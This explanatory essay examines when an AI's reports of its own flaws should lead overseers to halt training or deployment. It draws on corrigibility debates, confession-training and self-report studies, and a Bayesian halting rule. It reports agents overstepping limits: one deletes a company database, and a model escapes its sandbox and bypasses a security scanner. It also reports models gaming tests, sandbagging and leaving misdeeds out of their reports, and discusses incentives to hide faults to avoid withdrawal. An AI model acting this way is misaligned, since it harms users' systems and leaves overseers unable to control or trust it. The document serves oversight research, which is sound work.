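# Deciding when flaws an AI reports in itself justify halting its training or deployment

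## What an AI's report of its own flaw leaves people to decide

Self-disclosure is an AI system's own report of a fault or misdeed. For example, a chatbot may admit that it ignored an instruction, or a coding system may write in its reasoning that it is about to bypass a security check. The system may volunteer the report, give it in answer to a question, or produce it through a channel that its developers trained for the purpose. A company's announcement about its model does not count.

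An AI's report of its own flaw leads to a halt only if an overseer, the person or body with authority to correct, stop or withdraw the system, decides on one. To decide, the overseer has to judge whether the report is true and how much the flaw matters. A halt here means any deliberate stop, from ending one work session to delaying the next model. AI developers faced this decision repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and doctors running drug trials and engineers preparing launches had faced versions of it for decades.

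### Whether a flawed AI will help to mend itself

The hopeful view is that the AI itself will side with its overseers. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for this view in *Corrigibility* (2017). He called an AI "corrigible" if it helps its overseers find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep effective control of it. Such an AI is disposed to assist with correction as well as accept it, which goes well beyond tolerating an off switch.

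Christiano had in mind an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which normally include being able to correct the AI. When the overseer presses the off button, the AI turns off because the overseer wants it to, so its designers don't have to balance its incentives delicately to make it indifferent to stopping. Earlier writers had argued that almost any goal-directed system would protect its goals from change. Christiano replied that this kind of AI is an exception, because the overseer has preferences about whether it does so.

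Suppose that training went slightly wrong, and the AI has only a rough idea of what its overseer wants. It can still work out that the overseer would want it to have a better idea, so it helps with the repair. If it takes part in designing a successor, it prefers one that fits the overseer's wishes more closely than it does itself. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning the range of starting points from which a system settles towards the same end. If he is right, designers only need to get training close enough to what they intended that the flawed system starts to help them find its flaws.

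But he said an AI gives no such protection if it cooperates only because it happens to share the overseer's long-term aims, since a slight difference in those aims would make the two adversaries. He also granted that an AI that learns corrigibility from training may fail in situations unlike its training, and that learned corrigibility is not an adequate defence against such failures.

Jeremy Gillen (2025) bases his objection on that gap in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake trials soon reveal leaks and drag, which the builder can fix, but the builder needs a theory of waves, rust and human error to prepare for conditions the lake cannot produce. For AI, the lake is the laboratory, where the system has little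 control over its situation and has not thought about how to improve itself. The storm comes after the system has helped to run ten large research projects, changed its own design and thought deeply about why it does what it does. Gillen argues that developers have no theory good enough to predict how these experiences will affect its aims. He says that testing and fixing will quickly remove the visible faults, then stop making progress while the serious ones remain.

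The easiest way to get rid of bad behaviour is to collect examples of it and train against them. The behaviour disappears, but nobody knows whether the training removed the cause or only taught the system to pass tests for it.

Gillen allows that an AI would find some problems through introspection, which it could then report to its developers. For most of the important changes in circumstance, though, the AI has not met the new conditions and, like the researchers, can only speculate about how it will behave in them. Similarly, a person can follow a habit for years without knowing that they would drop it after careful thought, so they can't tell anyone beforehand that they would.

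He then describes a weaker case, which most resembles present systems. In this case, an AI has a fairly strong desire to be truthful and no particular desire to help its developers. It does not look for flaws in itself, but if someone asks, it tells the truth about anything it has noticed. The humans cannot be sure how far to trust it. They now bear more of the responsibility, since they have to think of the right questions, check the answers as best they can and work out what to change.

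Gillen forecasts that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail", but his support for so strong a claim is thin. He imagined designs that would pass every test and later go wrong, then made a gut-level estimate of how likely they are, and he lists ways this exercise could mislead in either direction. A commenter asked why an AI could not notice a change in itself as it began and raise the alarm. Gillen accepted that it might if the change is gradual, though he expects many changes to be too fast or too messy to catch. These doubts do not undermine his narrower point that an honest AI can report only what it has noticed, and somebody else has to decide what to do about the rest. Gillen also agrees with his opponents' best argument, that every fault caught improves the odds. But he says the gains level off, and developers must then choose between going on and stopping until they understand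 their systems better.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for something between Christiano's helper and Gillen's truthful witness. Under its guidance, Claude should be as transparent about itself as it can. When asked, Claude should try to predict its own behaviour accurately and report unsafe conduct by other AIs, including other copies of Claude. Anthropic also concedes that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model knowing. The guidance describes what Anthropic wants from Claude, and people need evidence to judge how far any model meets it.

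### How a flaw comes to light and what can stop

Models sometimes disclose flaws unprompted. While working on a long task, a model may tell the user that it is evading a restriction, or write this in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before acting or answering. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) records both in one system. A chain of thought is closer to working notes than to a report, since the model does not address it to anyone. It may not reflect everything that drives the behaviour, and a disclosure in it goes unnoticed unless someone reads it.

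Other reports are answers to questions, and the wording of the question matters a great deal. An overseer can often check the answer to "What did you do?" against a log, but "What would you do?" calls for a prediction, and models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve model set-ups from six laboratories behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates of bad behaviour in different situations. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

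Showing the models the exact test questions raised the figure to 0.24. Their answers did just as well, at 0.28, when the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' predictions about themselves fitted the model under test better still, at 0.35. So the answers reflected some knowledge of how AI assistants behave, but hardly any of the particular model answering. Putting the question in the second person reliably made the answers more flattering. Where a high rate meant harm, models gave figures about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for an AI agent in general. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback, whatever the subject.

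Blandfort and Pawar tested models' predictions of their own behaviour, so their result does not show that models misreport what they have already done. In the multi-step evaluations, the models saw only the opening situation, and anyone might struggle to forecast from that. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites contrary evidence from experiments which found that language models have some privileged access to facts about themselves. Both findings can hold if the access is narrow. An overseer still has reason to prefer a system's behavioural history to its self-report, because a separate model that read this history predicted the system's behaviour better than the system did when it read the same history.

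Developers can also train a model to report its own flaws. In a confession, the model gives its answer and then states separately whether it broke instructions, and training rewards that statement only for honesty. According to *Split Personality Training*, models in the original work on confessions rarely failed to report misbehaviour. Another method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, trains a model to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and its developers found that this carried over to admitting hidden objectives. Both methods change the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that the model uses for its ordinary work, so they could in theory make it worse at that work. The method in *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training a small add-on to do the honest reporting, which stays switched off while the main model answers.

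Overseers also learn of flaws from sources other than the model, such as automated monitors that read its actions, tests before release, users, outside researchers and victims. The same incident may produce an alert, a log and an admission from the model within hours, so a halt that follows a self-report may not have happened because of it.

An overseer's options range from pausing or ending one session to declining to start the next model. OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may review what happened and let the work continue. A company can also suspend internal use of a model, which interrupts whatever its staff were doing with it. Halting a training run is a bigger step. The run may be pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, or reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers score the model's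 attempts at tasks and reinforce what scores well. Halting either can be right even before any customer has used the model, because, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* observed in August 2026, the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their abilities. Halting a release means holding back a finished model or withdrawing one that the public already uses. Declining to start the next model makes sense when the flaw seems to lie in the training method rather than in one model.

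### Rules written beforehand and discretion

An overseer may have settled some of this before any report arrives by adopting a precommitted stopping criterion, a written condition that requires a halt if it is met. The alternative is discretion, which means deciding whether to halt after seeing the evidence, without a binding rule. With a written criterion, people make the judgement before they know which project it will stop, but discretion lets them consider facts that nobody foresaw.

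AI developers already publish conditional promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of companies' frameworks for handling severe risks. In its example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. This precommitment is not a stopping criterion, because it triggers safeguards while work continues. NVIDIA's framework, as the report summarizes it, requires approval from a business unit leader at its second-highest level of model risk and from an independent committee at the highest. That rule specifies who decides but leaves the decision to their discretion.

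Firm promises to stop are rarer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on whether they had a policy to pause development when safeguards fell short. Four scored 50%, the highest mark given, and the other eight scored 25% or below. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" at critical levels of capability, but did not address what would happen to models already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves whoever is in charge at the time to judge whether they are. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training; such promises are hard to keep while competitors carry on.

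### When a report justifies a halt

Whether the overseer decides early or late, the choice has the same basic structure. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm if work continues, *H* the cost of that harm and *C* the cost of halting. Continuing carries an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Halting costs *C* for certain and, in the simplest case, prevents the harm altogether. Halting is the cheaper course when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which gives the rule:

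halt when *p* > *C* / *H*

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If the harm would be a hundred times as bad as the halt, halting is worthwhile once the chance of harm passes 1%. If the harm would be twice as bad, the chance must pass 50%.

An example with invented numbers shows where a self-report enters. Suppose that 2% of models like this one have a serious flaw, and that such a flaw leads to harm whenever work continues. A flawed model reports the flaw 90% of the time. A sound model also produces a report 5% of the time, because models sometimes accuse themselves wrongly. In a thousand such models the counts come out like this:

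| | Reports a flaw | Reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No serious flaw | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 models that report a flaw, 18 have one, so a report raises the chance of a serious flaw from 2% to about 27%. Most reports are false alarms, even from a channel that catches nine flaws in ten, because sound models are much more common than flawed ones.

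The overseer now has to decide whether to halt, given a 27% chance that the flaw is real. If the harm would be ten times as bad as the halt, the threshold for halting is 10%, so the overseer halts. If the harm would be three times as bad, the threshold is 33%, so the overseer continues. The model, the report and its reliability are the same in both cases.

Researchers can estimate the 90% by building test models with known flaws and counting how often those models report them. They can estimate the 5% by counting reports from models in which they have found no flaws, though a few of those models may have flaws that everyone missed. The 2% is much less certain, because developers have produced few models of any one kind, each new one differs from the last, and a serious flaw may go unrecorded. Small changes to it also change the result considerably, since the same report would raise a starting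 chance of 1% to about 15%, and one of 5% to about 49%. The result also depends on the assumption that every flaw leads to harm. If only one flaw in three did, the 27% would fall to 9%, and the overseer whose threshold for halting is 10% would continue.

Gillen's ship is also a reason to doubt the measured rates. Researchers get these rates from flaws they knew how to plant, under conditions they knew how to create. Models may report a flaw far less often if it appears only after months of work.

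Weighing a halt against the harm it might prevent requires value judgements. Accountants can estimate the price of idle computers and late sales, but people have to decide how much a delay to useful research should count, and whether a loss to shareholders matters as much as an injury to a stranger who never agreed to the risk. No experiment would settle whether the harm is three times as bad as the halt or ten times, so two overseers who agree on every measured number can reasonably disagree about it.

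A fully corrigible AI would not remove this difficulty, because it defers to the overseer's values whatever they are. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) argues against Christiano that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted, and that an AI that faithfully serves them passes the distortion on. One of its examples is that many powerful people like advisers who confirm what they already believe. An overseer like this who is given an unwelcome 27% can, without disputing the evidence, decide that halting would do more harm than everyone had thought.

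How strong a report needs to be also depends on the size of the halt. Pausing one session may cause almost no disruption compared with the harm it could prevent, so a weak report is enough. The same report may be far too weak to justify cancelling the next model, which would be a major loss. A small halt can also give the overseer time to investigate, update *p*, and reconsider the larger one.

### What silence is worth

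In the table, 2 of the 933 models that report nothing are flawed, a chance of about 0.2%, which is roughly a tenth of the risk before asking. That would be low enough for many purposes. But if the harm is a thousand times as bad as the halt, the threshold for stopping is 0.1%, and the overseer should stop even though the model has reported nothing. If the harm is less than about four times as bad as the halt, the overseer should carry on even after a report. With these numbers, asking the model can change the decision only when the harm is between about 4 and 470 times as bad as the halt.

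These results assume that flawed models report their flaw 90% of the time. If they report it only 20% of the time, silence lowers the chance of a flaw only from 2% to 1.7%, and a report raises it only to about 7.5%, too little to justify a halt even when the harm is ten times as bad. If flawed and sound models produce reports equally often, neither a report nor silence changes the chance of a flaw. The flattering answers that Blandfort and Pawar collected suggest that silence in reply to "would you ever do this?" deserves little weight. For the flaws that worry Gillen most, those that no one, including the model, has noticed yet, the reporting rate is close to zero, so silence gives an overseer no new information about them.

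## Models trained to confess misbehaviour

In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that it was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. This erased the live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

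The damage revealed the flaw. When Jeremy Crane, the founder, then confronted the agent, it wrote a full admission. It had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, and had broken a standing instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane published the admission with a 30-hour timeline of the disruption. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching him. Crane told ABC News that he would still use AI every day and that "you'd be stupid not to", though he also said he had thought he was protected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss.

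Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argued that nobody should rely on such a confession to decide who was at fault. The models behind coding agents are as sycophantic as consumer chatbots, and the writer said that such a forceful confession would raise the suspicion that the human had made the mistake.

Railway's own account supports part of the objection. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume. But the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the job needed, and Railway's programming interface carried out deletions at once, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. The admission that Gizmodo reprinted was accurate about what the agent did,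 which a log could confirm, but left out both of these reasons for the extent of the damage. An overseer who relied on it alone might have withdrawn the agent and left the next one able to do the same damage. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, which reduces the harm a repeat would cause and so weakens the case for a halt.

### A reward for honesty alone

Crane's agent produced its admission as ordinary chat, in reply to an accusing customer. A trained confession is meant to be more dependable, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) sets out the training in four steps:

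1. The model answers a request as usual, and a reward model (a second AI system that scores outputs during training) grades the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists every instruction and constraint that its answer should have met, including the unstated ones, assesses whether it met each, and notes anything ambiguous or uncertain.
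3. A separate reward model grades only the confession, on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the doubts covered.
4. Training applies this grade to the confession alone, so it neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

If the model cheats on a coding test, gets full marks and then admits the cheating, it keeps the marks and earns a further reward for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where culprits can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime.

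The model might still lie in its confession, because the grader usually can't tell what happened. Barak and his co-authors argue that honesty still earns more reward on average. If *q* is the chance that the grader credits an honest admission and *d* is the chance that it accepts a false denial, the model does better by admitting the fault whenever *q* > *d*. In their coding example, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance of getting past the grader, so training favours the cheat. The grader might also accept a false denial half the time. But an admission can point to the line of code that cheats, which is easy to check, so *q* should be above 50%.

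The researchers tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the grader increasingly missed the failures. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

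This supports the argument for faults that are easy to demonstrate. A model's reason for giving a wrong answer is harder to prove, since there may be no line of code that shows it. In such cases, *q* may be no higher than *d*. A grader that rewards admissions too readily could also teach a model to admit faults it does not have.

### What the trained model confessed and what it missed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged across the tests, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This average includes the occasions when the model behaved well, so it doesn't measure the share of misbehaviour that went unreported. A model would score 4.4% if it misbehaved half the time and hid 8.8% of its misdeeds, or if it misbehaved a tenth of the time and hid 44% of them.

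The results by test are more informative. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 tests, which means that in the remaining test it hid more than it admitted. Five of the tests concerned hallucination, in which a model states invented facts as true. Across those five:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
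|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. They imply that the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also falsely confessed in about a fifth of the answers without hallucinations, and about 22% of its confessions were false.

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed reports to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. If so, the model was rarely trying to deceive, but the limit Gillen described still applied.

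Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training changed little. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often said outright that it had failed an objective and less often said that it was unsure. In one test, though, the trained model appeared to confess less often. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, under a stated rule that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess that the researchers read, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit.

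They also point out that a confession follows a fixed form, so a model may answer every question honestly and never mention a problem the form doesn't ask about. A chain of thought might reveal that problem. In an early comparison, automated monitors often did worse with confessions than with chains of thought, although the datasets mostly measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which is not the same as wrongdoing. Confessions had the advantage of working even when the model wrote no chain of thought.

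OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept that used little computation and training data. Barak's group wants to add it to all of the company's ordinary reinforcement learning, which is feasible because the grader does not need to know the right answers. Other laboratories have tried different methods with the same aim. According to *Split Personality Training*, Anthropic found that training models to be more honest in normal conversation can also improve their self-reports.

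### Agents that report while they act

A confession comes after the answer, and by then an agent may already have deleted a database. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they misbehave. They collected examples from 45 simulated environments in which an agent had instructions to pursue a hidden task while doing the user's work. They then inserted a call to the reporting tool beside each action that served the hidden task, and trained each model on about 400 pairs of examples. They wanted to instil a habit of reporting, which they think is easier than making a model honest or changing its goals.

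The rate at which an agent's covert misbehaviour succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 15 test environments included programming, system administration and office work.

Like OpenAI's 4.4%, these rates combine the chance that the misbehaviour succeeds with the chance that it goes unreported. If the agents succeeded about as often after training as before, GPT-4.1 failed to report roughly 11% of its successful misbehaviour, Gemini 22% and GPT-4.1 mini 42%, even though their training was very similar.

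The agents made almost no false reports in honest sessions. An outside monitor based on GPT-4.1, set to flag 5% of honest sessions, missed between 38% and 46% of the misdeeds that the agents reported. The training carried over to scenarios in which nobody had told the agent to misbehave, which matters because overseers worry mostly about unprompted misbehaviour.

### What agents leave out of ordinary reports

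Most agents have no special reporting channel, and their users learn what happened from a closing message. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, studied what those messages omit. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file or fetching a web page, and introduced ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a denied permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent took an action that the researchers rated medium or high in severity, such as bypassing an access control or emailing a stranger for the missing data.

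The agents reported only 51% of this behaviour to the user. Their closing messages also left out 41% of the unsafe actions they carried out successfully, so abandoned plans and failed attempts do not explain the gap. Agents running GPT-5 reported 86% of such behaviour in OpenAI's Codex but only 54% in another system, Magentic-One, so a reporting rate depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

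Some reports were only partly true. In one run, an agent got around a network block and saved the instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. Its closing message mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions, so a user who read it would have thought there was nothing more to deal with.

Nobody asked these agents to list their failures, and the models and tasks differed from OpenAI's, so comparing the two sets of results is not a fair test of confessions. The comparison does show that overseers may learn little about an agent's failures unless they ask.

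Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, examined whether agents stay silent because they fail to notice a problem. They set coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or tampering with the tests. Five of the seven models cheated, in a total of 467 episodes. The agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of these episodes, but explained it clearly in only 30% of the closing reports. In 34% of the episodes, the agent recognized the conflict and then either didn't mention it or misdescribed its code.

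Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes. Ozer and Nti designed the analysis of reports after reading the transcripts, and AI judges classified them, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Even so, confusion can't explain most of the failures to disclose here, whatever its role in OpenAI's tests.

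Repeating the same training can also produce models that differ widely in how often they admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The share of puzzles it solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, they copied a half-trained model ten times and changed only the randomness in the rest of its training. The copies admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

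Confessions should probably be steadier than this, because training rewards them directly. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models to use a polite phrase whenever a particular marker appeared, and the models in 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. But a developer who has measured one model's reporting rate cannot safely assume that its successor will have the same rate.

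### False confessions across a million sessions

Suppose a model handles a million sessions and seriously misbehaves in 100 of them. It confesses to 90 of those, but it also confesses falsely in some small share of the other 999,900. How useful its confessions are depends on how small that share is.

| False confessions per honest session | True confessions | False confessions | Share that are true |
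|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

In this example, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces eleven false confessions for every true one. It is also hard to show that the rate is much lower. If researchers run 1,000 honest sessions and see no false reports, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow about 3,000 false confessions in the million sessions.

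Outside detectors for agents have run into the same problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that catches 63% of failed runs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. A quarter of its flags are right if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are right if 1% fail. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that produced 12.2 false alerts for each true one when 2% of sessions contained an attack.

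That detector's accuracy also depended on what the innocent sessions looked like. When they were ordinary, 11.7% of its alerts were correct, but when they closely resembled attacks, 3.9% were. Confessions may have a similar weakness. If a model falsely accuses itself mainly when its instructions are ambiguous, tests on clearly specified tasks will make its confessions look more reliable than they are in messier work.

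A developer could commit in advance to halting a release after any confession. With one false confession per thousand honest sessions, the first would come after about a thousand sessions on average, so a widely used model would be withdrawn almost at once. Even with one per million, the chance of at least one false confession in a million honest sessions would be 63%. The rule would also halt a release over trivial faults, such as miscounting the words in a letter, which one model rightly confessed as a broken instruction.

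Such a rule can work if each confession of serious misbehaviour pauses only its own session. In the case shown in the 0.1% row of the table, there would be about 1,090 pauses in a million sessions, and a reviewer could compare each confession with the logs. If the review confirmed 95% of the true confessions and mistakenly confirmed 2% of the false ones, about 86 true cases and 20 false ones would remain. A confirmed report would then be right about four times in five, and a company could reasonably tie a larger halt to it. The reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the model, or the same misunderstanding may mislead both. Someone also has to decide which misbehaviour counts as serious, preferably before the confessions arrive.

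Developers could also base a criterion on the total number of confessions. In the same example, chance would typically move the total of 1,090 up or down by about 33. If serious misbehaviour doubled, the model would make about 90 more confessions, enough to stand out even if nobody could tell which confessions were true. This works only if the rate of false confessions stays the same across models, and the results from Feng and colleagues give reason to doubt that.

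### Whether a model would confess to its own withdrawal

OpenAI's promise that nothing in a confession counts against the model covers rewards in training, but not what the company does with the model afterwards. If developers withdraw models that confess to serious faults, they penalise confession, which the training was designed to avoid.

This could reduce reporting even if no model thinks about its own survival. Suppose that two training runs produce models with the same flaw, which shows up in five test sessions. One model reports failures at the highest rate that Feng's group found in their 20 runs, and the other at the lowest. If each report is independent, the first model has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of not reporting the flaw in any of the five sessions, while the second has a 23% chance. A developer who discards every model that confesses and trains another will therefore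 tend to release a model that has the flaw but didn't report it.

Training can also penalize honesty by accident. When Feng and co-workers gave a failed attempt a low score, the penalty applied to the whole output, including the sentence that admitted the failure. In a small pilot, exempting that sentence from the penalty raised the rate of admission by 19 percentage points on average. OpenAI's design avoids the problem by scoring the confession separately. That protection would be lost if developers used a confession as grounds for penalizing the answer it described, since an admission would then reduce the model's reward.

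It's less clear whether a model would hold back a confession because it expected to be withdrawn from use. Some models do respond to what they are told about their overseers. When Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file, Kimi K3's cheating fell from 57 of 60 episodes to 26 of 60, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 97% to 75%. The other models that cheated did so about as often as before. In 35% of all cheating episodes, the agent considered in its reasoning whether a grader or reviewer would notice.

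They also threatened some agents with shutdown. Among the three models that cheated in the main study, the rate was 67% with the threat and 68% without any pressure. But the threat was meant to put pressure on the agents, so this result doesn't show whether a model would hide a fault to avoid being withdrawn. OpenAI's sandbagging test is closer to answering that question, since the model misbehaved to stay deployable and its confessions tended to leave out that motive. However, the researchers considered most of those cases borderline, and a few ambiguous reports from one test are weak evidence for such an important claim.

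A corrigible AI, as Christiano described it, would confess anyway because its overseers would want to know. The incentive against confessing matters for models that are less corrigible, and overseers most need confessions from those models. Lee and colleagues hope that a model will find a trained habit hard to suppress even when it is acting covertly, so a reporting tool may be more reliable than a confession that depends on rewards for honesty. This is their intuition about how the method works, and they did not test it in a setting where reporting would lead to the model's withdrawal.

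Requiring independent evidence before any large halt would help a little. A false confession would then lead to a pause at most, but a true one could still lead to withdrawal, so a model able to predict this would still have an incentive not to confess. Developers could measure the effect of this incentive by planting the same fault in two copies of a model, telling one copy that confirmed confessions lead to withdrawal and the other that they lead only to repair, and counting how often each confesses.

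## OpenAI's pause of a long-running model inside the company

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and its staff had limited, monitored use of it. On 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, the company disclosed that it had paused this use because the model kept looking for ways round restrictions. It gave no date for the pause. OpenAI is the only source for these events. Tarre (2026) retold the company's account the next day in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, without adding any independent verification.

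### What the model disclosed and what it did not

OpenAI's earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program away from outside systems. This model often kept trying. In one internal test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in it and then made the post.

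OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The post leaked only a training trick, so the damage was slight, but halting the model could not undo the leak, and a confidential file might have leaked the same way.

OpenAI does not mention the model reporting this itself. It says that limited, monitored use revealed the model's problems, but does not specify whether a monitor, an employee or someone outside the company noticed the post first.

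In the other episode OpenAI describes, the model was working on a problem when it saw that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to get hold of them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then bypassed the scanner and stated openly, in comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so.

OpenAI's model made its statement unprompted, while it was still working, whereas PocketOS's agent admitted its fault only after the damage, when the customer accused it. The statement also revealed the purpose of the model's actions, which can be hard to work out from a log. As OpenAI points out, each step in a long session can look acceptable even though the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. A false alarm is unlikely when a model describes a bypass that it is carrying out, because an overseer can use the log to confirm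 it. The overseer then only has to judge how much the flaw matters.

But the model did not wait for an answer. A corrigible AI, in Christiano's sense, would keep its overseers informed and leave them in control, but this one only kept them informed. Its comments could have prevented the breach only if someone had read them in time, which is a lot to expect when a model is built to work unattended for hours or days.

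OpenAI does not say whether the user read the comments, or whether its staff learned of the episode from the comments, the model's reasoning or a monitor. It attributes the pause to "incidents like these", which include the GitHub post. The case therefore shows that a model can disclose a breach unprompted, but not that the disclosure caused the pause.

### A cheap halt

This pause caused little disruption compared with most halts because only OpenAI's own staff lost access to the model. The company also had direct evidence of the flaw, so halting made sense even if the likely harm was modest. The case is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI would do if customers were using the model.

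GPT-5.6, which the company released that summer, had a milder version of the same fault. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* quotes OpenAI's description of the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "overly agentic in circumventing restrictions", and reports that Sol sometimes lied to users.

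OpenAI may have had good reasons to pause one model and release the other. The paused model could keep trying to get around a restriction for an hour, and perhaps it misbehaved far more often. But OpenAI didn't publish how often it misbehaved, so outsiders can't tell how much worse a model has to be before the company pauses it.

### The repairs

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and it trained the model to remember them better. That training could plausibly help in cases like the GitHub post, where the model followed the contest's instructions over OpenAI's. It would less obviously help with the scanner, because the model had just written that it was getting around a restriction and so is unlikely to have forgotten it.

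The main change outside the model was a monitor that checks the whole session, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. But the user who can let a paused session continue is also the person waiting for the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main published policy on severe risks, suggests checking such an arrangement by studying whether users with the relevant expertise understand the monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. OpenAI did not report such a study for the new monitor.

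### "Considerably more"

To test the repairs, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then decided limited access could resume.

OpenAI did not publish how many sessions it replayed, how many misaligned actions occurred, or how many the old and new safeguards caught. If the old safeguards had caught 2 of 20 misaligned actions and the new ones 10, the new ones would have caught considerably more but still missed half. A small sample is also weak evidence about rare events. If 20 replays produced no serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 replays without a serious miss.

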